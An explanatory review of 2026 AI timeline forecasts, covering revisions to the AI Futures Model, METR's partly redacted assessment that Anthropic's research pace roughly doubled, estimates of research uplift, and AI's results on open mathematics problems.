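The largest revision came in November, after METR assessed the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that assessment to work out that AI was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In *AI 2027*, AI's contribution reaches that level five months later. This is a larger effect than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things other than research labour.

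The update used five simple methods and the AI Futures Model to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research and development at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
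| A toy model by Davidson, if software can sustain an explosion | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, with AI's acceleration at 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last row, Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model many times with random inputs and threw out every run in which AI's acceleration did not match their estimate for November. The median date in the remaining runs was February 2027. In a typical one, AI had reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because acceleration usually grew faster than that in the runs that matched the November estimate.

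The forecasters' adjusted view is a little slower than the filtered result. They all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, unless people deliberately slow development down. They urge companies to pause or slow down first, because no company is on track to make such an AI safe.

Filtering is a good way to use a model after an unexpected result, but its serious weakness is that the forecast then depends on a small and unusual set of runs. Even Kokotajlo's August version, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. The runs that reached it combined inputs from the far ends of ranges that the forecasters had mostly guessed. Filtering also selects only among inputs, so any error in the equations carries over to the filtered forecast. Lifland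 and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and came to no strong conclusion.

The estimate of 1.7 may also be too high. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, but it would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3. AI's part would then be only about 1.2, the same as the figure used for May, and there would be much less to explain. The simple methods don't remove this doubt, because several of them also depend on figures from Anthropic.

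Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is becoming more automated but thinks the update goes too far. METR's evidence concerns AI research at an AI company. People who expect superintelligence much later often agree that AI will soon be good at that, but argue that it will then lack data from other kinds of work. Evidence of faster AI research shouldn't change their minds about that lack of data. The AI Futures Model treats the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more of the same research, and relies on a rough translation from research ability to general ability. The 35–65% estimate is therefore much less secure than the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

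Mowshowitz thinks the chance of even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. On this evidence, that seems a better estimate than the filtered model's. Many of the methods put the date so late in 2027 that a delay of a few months would push it into 2028.

### Grading the scenario

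In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their numerical predictions from *AI 2027* against events. They compared how fast each quantity had actually changed with how fast it changed in the story. Overall, progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August.

The single percentage combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace that the old model implied, but at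 only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which was drawn incorrectly.

The 65% figure also depends on the averaging method, which gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse measure.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's speedup of research, the most important quantity, was only 17% of what the story predicted for that point, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The AI 2027 side replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the story's figure, which is evidence that people find the systems useful. Part of the shortfall came from the starting point. The authors had since decided that AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought, so by the end of the year the speedup had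 only about reached the level where the story began.

Within nine months, the same authors estimated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the story. The two comparisons don't measure exactly the same thing, but such a large change shows how little anyone knew about AI's effect on research. Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend than the time horizon if there were data on it.

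The less technical predictions had mixed results. The group thinks the story was right about coding automation in early 2026 and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. The story wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and it was apparently also wrong about how well the leading company would protect itself against hackers. In one survey, the public paid much less attention to AI than predicted, and the group calls this its biggest error.

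An average pace is also a crude way to predict dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. All these dates assume that a lag or lead in one year continues in the next, which is doubtful given how much AI's effect on research swung during 2026.

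### What the revisions say about the method

In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. In November, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. An AI that replaces every researcher also replaces the coders, so this implies that an Automated Coder was likely by then too. He therefore moved his Automated Coder median at least two years earlier in less than three months.

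Forecasters should update on important new evidence, and Lifland's 80% range in August began in June 2027. The revisions are a better argument against planning around the group's medians than against its forecasts as a whole. A government that read "January 2030" and gave itself three years would have been poorly served, but the 10% chance before mid-2027 would have given it a reason to hurry.

Every update in 2026 moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. Three updates are too few to show that the group failed to do this. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months.

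The largest part of the delay in December came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The November evidence suggested that this estimate was now too low. The December corrections still made sense, because diminishing returns are real and the old model should have included them. The most useful lesson is that more careful equations couldn't make up for the lack of a good measurement of the speedup from AI, since one measurement at one company changed the forecast more than a year of improvements to the model did.

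### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa wanted to know whether a much simpler model would give a similar answer. His METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he wrote in about 15 hours in February 2026, uses eight parameters and no time horizon. Its median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, although the note gives mid-2032 in one place.

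The first equation is a version of the growth equation:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so once AI can do 99% of them all, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labour and computing power, and β again stands for ideas getting harder to find.

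In the second equation, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. Automation speeds up, then slows as it approaches 100%, which it never reaches. The curve's steepness, v, is the automation velocity. Kwa usually reports its inverse, 1/v, which is between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, effective compute must rise about 20-fold (e³) for the automated share to go from 50% to 73%.

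A rough calculation with middle values comes close to Kwa's date. In January 2026 AI could do perhaps 37.5% of the tasks, and effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, combining a fivefold gain in software with a 2.6-fold gain in chips. If that growth continued, AI would reach 99% in the autumn of 2031. The fastest automation velocity would move that date up to around the start of 2029, and the slowest would delay it to 2034. Kwa's median is later than 2031 largely because growth in chips and staff slows after 2029.

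Kwa assumed that AI never does all the research, that better research taste has no separate effect, and that when AI can't do a task, extra AI work elsewhere does nothing to make up for it. These assumptions delay automation, while the assumption that more compute can always replace labour to some extent speeds it up. The feedback loop in this model is surprisingly weak. With middle values for the exponents, automating 99% of the work speeds up research only about 2.6-fold, and most of the growth in research output comes from more chips. The date is more convincing as a slow case because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Kwa thought any reasonable model would give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it.

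Data from later in 2026 bear on three of the inputs, the simplest of which is the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of that speedup happened before February 2026, so Kwa's fivefold rate may already include it, but the rate probably doesn't include the doubling METR found at Anthropic. If effective compute grew twice as fast from November 2026 onwards, the rough calculation would give 99% automation in spring 2029 instead of autumn 2031.

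The share of tasks already automated is harder to estimate. Kwa's range for January, 25% to 50%, corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April would mean a share of 75% and make the forecast date almost two years earlier. The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's study would mean 4% to 17% and make the date later. Anthropic's figure is probably too high and METR's too low, so Kwa's range still looks reasonable.

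Automation velocity (v) may need the biggest change. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did largely by itself rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A rise that fast implies a 1/v of about 0.3, or 0.6 if effective compute was growing at twice the usual rate. The lowest value Kwa used was 1.5, and lower values mean faster automation. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic counted the work AI did and Kwa's f is the work it could do. The share could have risen because staff started to trust AI with jobs it could already manage. A new model released during that period could also make the pace look unusually fast. But along with the starting share, automation velocity is the input most worth measuring again, because Kwa found that the date depended much more on it and on how quickly ideas get harder to find than on anything else.

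## METR's 2026 measurement inside Anthropic

Forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026 largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that its pace had doubled and that AI was the main cause, so outsiders have to judge both conclusions from the small part that is public.

### Eleven weeks of access

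The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

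Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team also saw test scores for models Anthropic had never released and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because an unreleased model can already help build the next one. METR did not ask to try these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, though METR could say when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said readers had to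 rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

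It is hard to guess in which direction Anthropic's interests would bias the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down. Evidence of fast progress could attract both investors and regulators.

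### The 1.9-fold estimate

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that passes harder tests gets a higher score, even if it never took the easier ones.

Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. The earlier trend must then have been about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made nearly two years of its former progress in one. The figure changes a good deal with the analysis:

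| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 come from different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's best models also get nearly everything right on a growing number of its tests, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

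METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the METR team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models also affect the estimated acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos, its most powerful line of models, with no lasting change in pace. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised this to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected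 only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### What caused the acceleration

Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but stressed that this judgement was very uncertain. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed on the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

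The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once, by about the same amount, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

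This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers, because OpenAI's faster pace would already be part of the earlier period. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that performance jumped once with the arrival of reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast as before. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so its reasoning training would have had to become much more effective some months later. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence that AI is causing most of the present acceleration, so outsiders can't tell whether that evidence rules this explanation out.

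dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model followed by a trend 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before also fits well. METR had rejected a jump with no lasting acceleration, but this version includes both. The Mythos models belong to a new line above Opus, so some of their advantage could come from a change that Anthropic can't repeat every year. Dprkay's own guess is that progress went at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

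### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to progress. AI must also plausibly be the cause of the speedup.

Anthropic has had trouble establishing in its published risk reports how close it is to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey of Anthropic's staff was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

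In August Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the pace had already more than doubled. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

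In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks the company has already passed it.

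It is less certain that Anthropic reached the threshold in its policy than that its pace doubled, because the policy and METR use different baselines. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate, while METR compared it with the average for March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, its pace could have doubled without reaching the threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

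Cotra argues that AI can double overall progress only if it makes researchers far more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

1. **Researchers improve only the software.** Suppose better software and more training compute contribute equally to effective compute, one unit of growth each per year. To raise the total from two units to four while training compute still adds one, software has to add three. Software progress must therefore be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
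2. **Researchers also need chips for experiments.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that software progress rises with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times the labour.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, it takes more labour to keep going at that pace than it took to reach it. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, while saying that much higher or lower figures are plausible.

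The next table repeats the first two steps for different amounts of acceleration, treating all of it as due to AI.

| Speedup of overall progress | Speedup of software progress | Labour needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by any speedup in this range, so the labour required is uncertain by a factor of nearly ten. It also depends on the proportions used in the first step. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for software, doubling overall progress would require software progress to be 3.4 times as fast. If labour and chips are poor substitutes for each other, the labour required could be much higher, or no amount might be enough.

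A rough calculation shows how much the third step can add. Suppose software normally triples in efficiency each year, AI has been speeding it up for six months, and the returns to research effort are 1.25. If software progress was twice as fast during those months, efficiency is now 1.7 times what it would have been. Keeping up that pace then takes about 1.5 times as much labour as at the start, which raises the earlier figure of 4 to about 6. If progress was three times as fast, the earlier figure of 9 rises to about 22. Cotra's estimate of 10 lies between 6 and 22, but a few more months at the same pace would raise both figures.

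Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that AI helps as much as giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside. Anthropic probably could not have got the same speedup by hiring more people, no matter how many, because larger teams duplicate work.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold. METR considered this very loose evidence. In a METR survey earlier in the year, people reported a median speedup of 3 times, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People can finish individual tasks much faster without increasing the value of their work by as much.

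### Eight times as much code

Code output suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to work out the true productivity gain. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do. If AI helps only with the code, eight times as much code makes them √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. Kwa found that this estimate changes little if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work, because the eightfold figure already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

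AI may also write more code to do the same job. A METR trial in early 2025 included ten programmers who did some tasks with AI and some without. They wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines with AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, for an uplift of 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for code they would not otherwise have written. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines and that half the code might have little value, which would leave an uplift of about 1.6.

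Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. In the simple version of Cotra's calculation, that uplift makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is the lower of the two figures that would not have surprised METR.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates. Kwa estimated uplift for April to June and counted only help with code, while Cotra estimated it for October and counted all kinds of help. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April and a twelvefold speedup in October. If true uplift also tripled, an uplift of 2.5 in the spring would have become 7.5 by the autumn. But staff were answering different questions in April and October, and some experts thought even the fourfold figure was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*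 considers it very unlikely that AI helped staff as much as having four times as many working hours would have.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the uplift in October was closer to 2.5 or 10. Cotra's method has the advantage of starting from the models Anthropic built, whereas Kwa's starts from the amount of code. But squaring an uncertain speedup makes the result very uncertain, so it would be wrong to treat the tenfold figure as a measurement.

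### What the companies count

AI companies publish several other measures of how much of their research AI can do. Tom's Hardware reports that by June 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. Its success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Anthropic also gives each new model some training code to speed up. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's overall progress sped up far less, because speeding up training code is only one part of the work and is unusually easy to check.

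Anthropic's figures, which cover more of the work, put the share of research that AI did largely by itself at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a large share does not necessarily mean a large speedup. If AI takes over 26% of the work and people concentrate on the rest, they finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup would be larger if AI also helped with the other 74%, as it surely does, and smaller if AI mostly did work that nobody would otherwise have done.

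In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% are not comparable, because OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its staff chose to hand over to agents, while Anthropic counts a share of all its research and development. OpenAI's figure could understate the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

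### Time horizons in November

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the time horizon would grow tenfold each year and reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

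OpenAI's agents fail at about half of much shorter tasks. If their time horizon on the company's own research is about three hours, that is roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the gap equals about 11 months of progress. The comparison is crude, but real research tasks often depend on knowledge of a company's systems and aren't designed to be easy to score.

METR also tested work that requires more judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement is hard to train by trial and error because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was right.

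These results matter for takeoff because choosing what to try is a large part of research taste. If AI remains poor at it, people will still have to direct the work, however quickly AI writes the code. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, it will make two years of progress each year, but an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the feedback loop still depends on people.

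*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important if true, but Anthropic redacted the details, and most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A shortage of chips or good judgement might also become obvious only once AI has sped up everything else.

Even if the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, that would be some evidence that the loop was getting stronger, because Cotra's third step implies that AI's help has to keep growing just to prevent progress from slowing. But the help could grow enough to maintain the pace without raising it.

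The most direct evidence would be scores for Anthropic's next few internal models. At 29 points a year, AECI rises about 14.5 points in six months. If the pace doubled smoothly over those six months, it would rise about 21 points, and if the pace doubled again, about 42 in the next six. The difference might be hard to distinguish from noise after six months, but it would be clear after a year. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, as nostalgebraist suspects, the scores should keep rising in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

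However, the index could hide an acceleration. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to new models, which may push the scores towards a straight line whatever the real trend. It would therefore help to know how much computation each successive model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

Companies would also have to show that AI caused the change. Dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and reads OpenAI's data as showing that its heaviest users of AI doubled their daily use in about five weeks, to $7,500 each at list prices. Part of the recent speedup may therefore come from heavier use of existing models, and spending can't keep doubling at that rate for long. A company could separate the effect of its newest model from these other causes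 by withholding it from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks and comparing their results with the other teams' results. If the gap between the teams grew with each new model while chips and staff stayed on trend, that would be much better evidence of an approaching explosion than another poll asking people how fast they feel they are working.

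## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of how fast AI passes human experts

In about 16 months, general-purpose AI models went from matching the best school pupils at mathematics to solving problems that professionals had failed to solve for generations. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the same will happen in AI research, and so expects superintelligence by 2030. The mathematical results are solid, but it is less clear how much we can infer from them about other kinds of work.

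### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2024, Patel recalls, a model could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports a score of 35 out of 42, which is gold-medal level. Olympiad answers are proofs that can run to several pages, so the result showed that a model could make a long argument correctly. But the organisers already knew the answers, and talented teenagers can find them in a few hours.

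The next test was on research questions. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI solve ten of them, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes. The experts who set the questions had already solved them, though OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before that. OpenAI's model attempted all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five attempts were probably correct, and one that the company had been confident about was wrong. AI could now do some of an expert's work, but other experts had to check which proofs were correct.

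In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had tried to solve this problem, so people could no longer say that AI had solved only minor problems that nobody had tried very hard to solve.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, including one on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that nobody had ruled out zeros from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out from a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. This limits the error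 in the usual estimate of the number of primes below 10¹⁶ to very roughly 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁸.

The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic superseded it by proving the full hypothesis while working with the company's internal models. Because a mathematician took part, the proof isn't evidence of what AI can do alone, but no mathematician had proved the hypothesis without AI.

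### How many problems, out of how many

Famous results are poor evidence of how often AI succeeds. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and reported solutions or progress on 372, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. OpenAI says the model solved special cases of another 27%. The company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, though Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check.

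A success rate of 9% would be poor if each attempt were expensive, but these were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the model needed about 11 attempts, or $1,100 to $11,000, for each problem on which it got anywhere. (The result on the Riemann hypothesis came from a different procedure and probably cost far more.)

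*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, a rate of 64 a year. Fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year, and the most in any single year was four.

A problem that is mentioned often isn't necessarily difficult, and a single new method may settle several related problems. But an increase of more than sixtyfold is large enough to allow for both objections. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticise the AI companies' aims but accept that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

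The data don't support the common explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A computer can search a great many cases, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372). Most of the rest were general proofs.

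The proofs seem to rely heavily on connecting distant fields. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, had a favourite trick of replacing a smooth geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

### Why Patel expects AI research to follow

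Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects so much progress in a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Superintelligence in the stricter sense, meaning AI well beyond the best experts, might take somewhat longer.

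His evidence includes METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but the new part of his argument is the comparison with mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas in it. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter. They can measure that, and they can use a method that works without knowing why. So an AI that could only grind through well-defined problems would be worth more to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

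Aaronson (2026) unintentionally supports this point in *The Mathocalypse*. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects uses to come if people understand the new ideas in them. A better training method, by contrast, is useful as soon as a company runs it.

Patel also thinks that progress in AI has mostly come from what current models do best, persistently trying many things and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His main example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, would help a model pass information across long sequences. If the necessary ideas were available for two years, an AI that had read all the research and kept trying combinations might have invented the transformer sooner.

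This is a plausible account of one invention, told by people who know how it turned out. Nobody in 2015 knew which of the many available parts were the right ones. Douglas's claim would be more convincing if an AI trained only on research from before 2015 could invent the transformer by itself.

### Asking questions and paying for answers

Toby Ord had already questioned in August how much AI's proofs show about its mathematical ability. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he points out that machines took over calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra over the last 40 years, and mathematicians moved on to other work. Machines may take over proof next. Higher-level work includes choosing which questions to ask and inventing whole new fields, such as probability theory. Ord finds very little evidence either way on whether AI can do these things.

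He explains why proving statements quickly is no substitute for finding good questions. There are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but took them in no particular order, would not have reached the unit distance problem by the time the last stars burned out. People somehow find the good questions while looking at very few of the bad ones.

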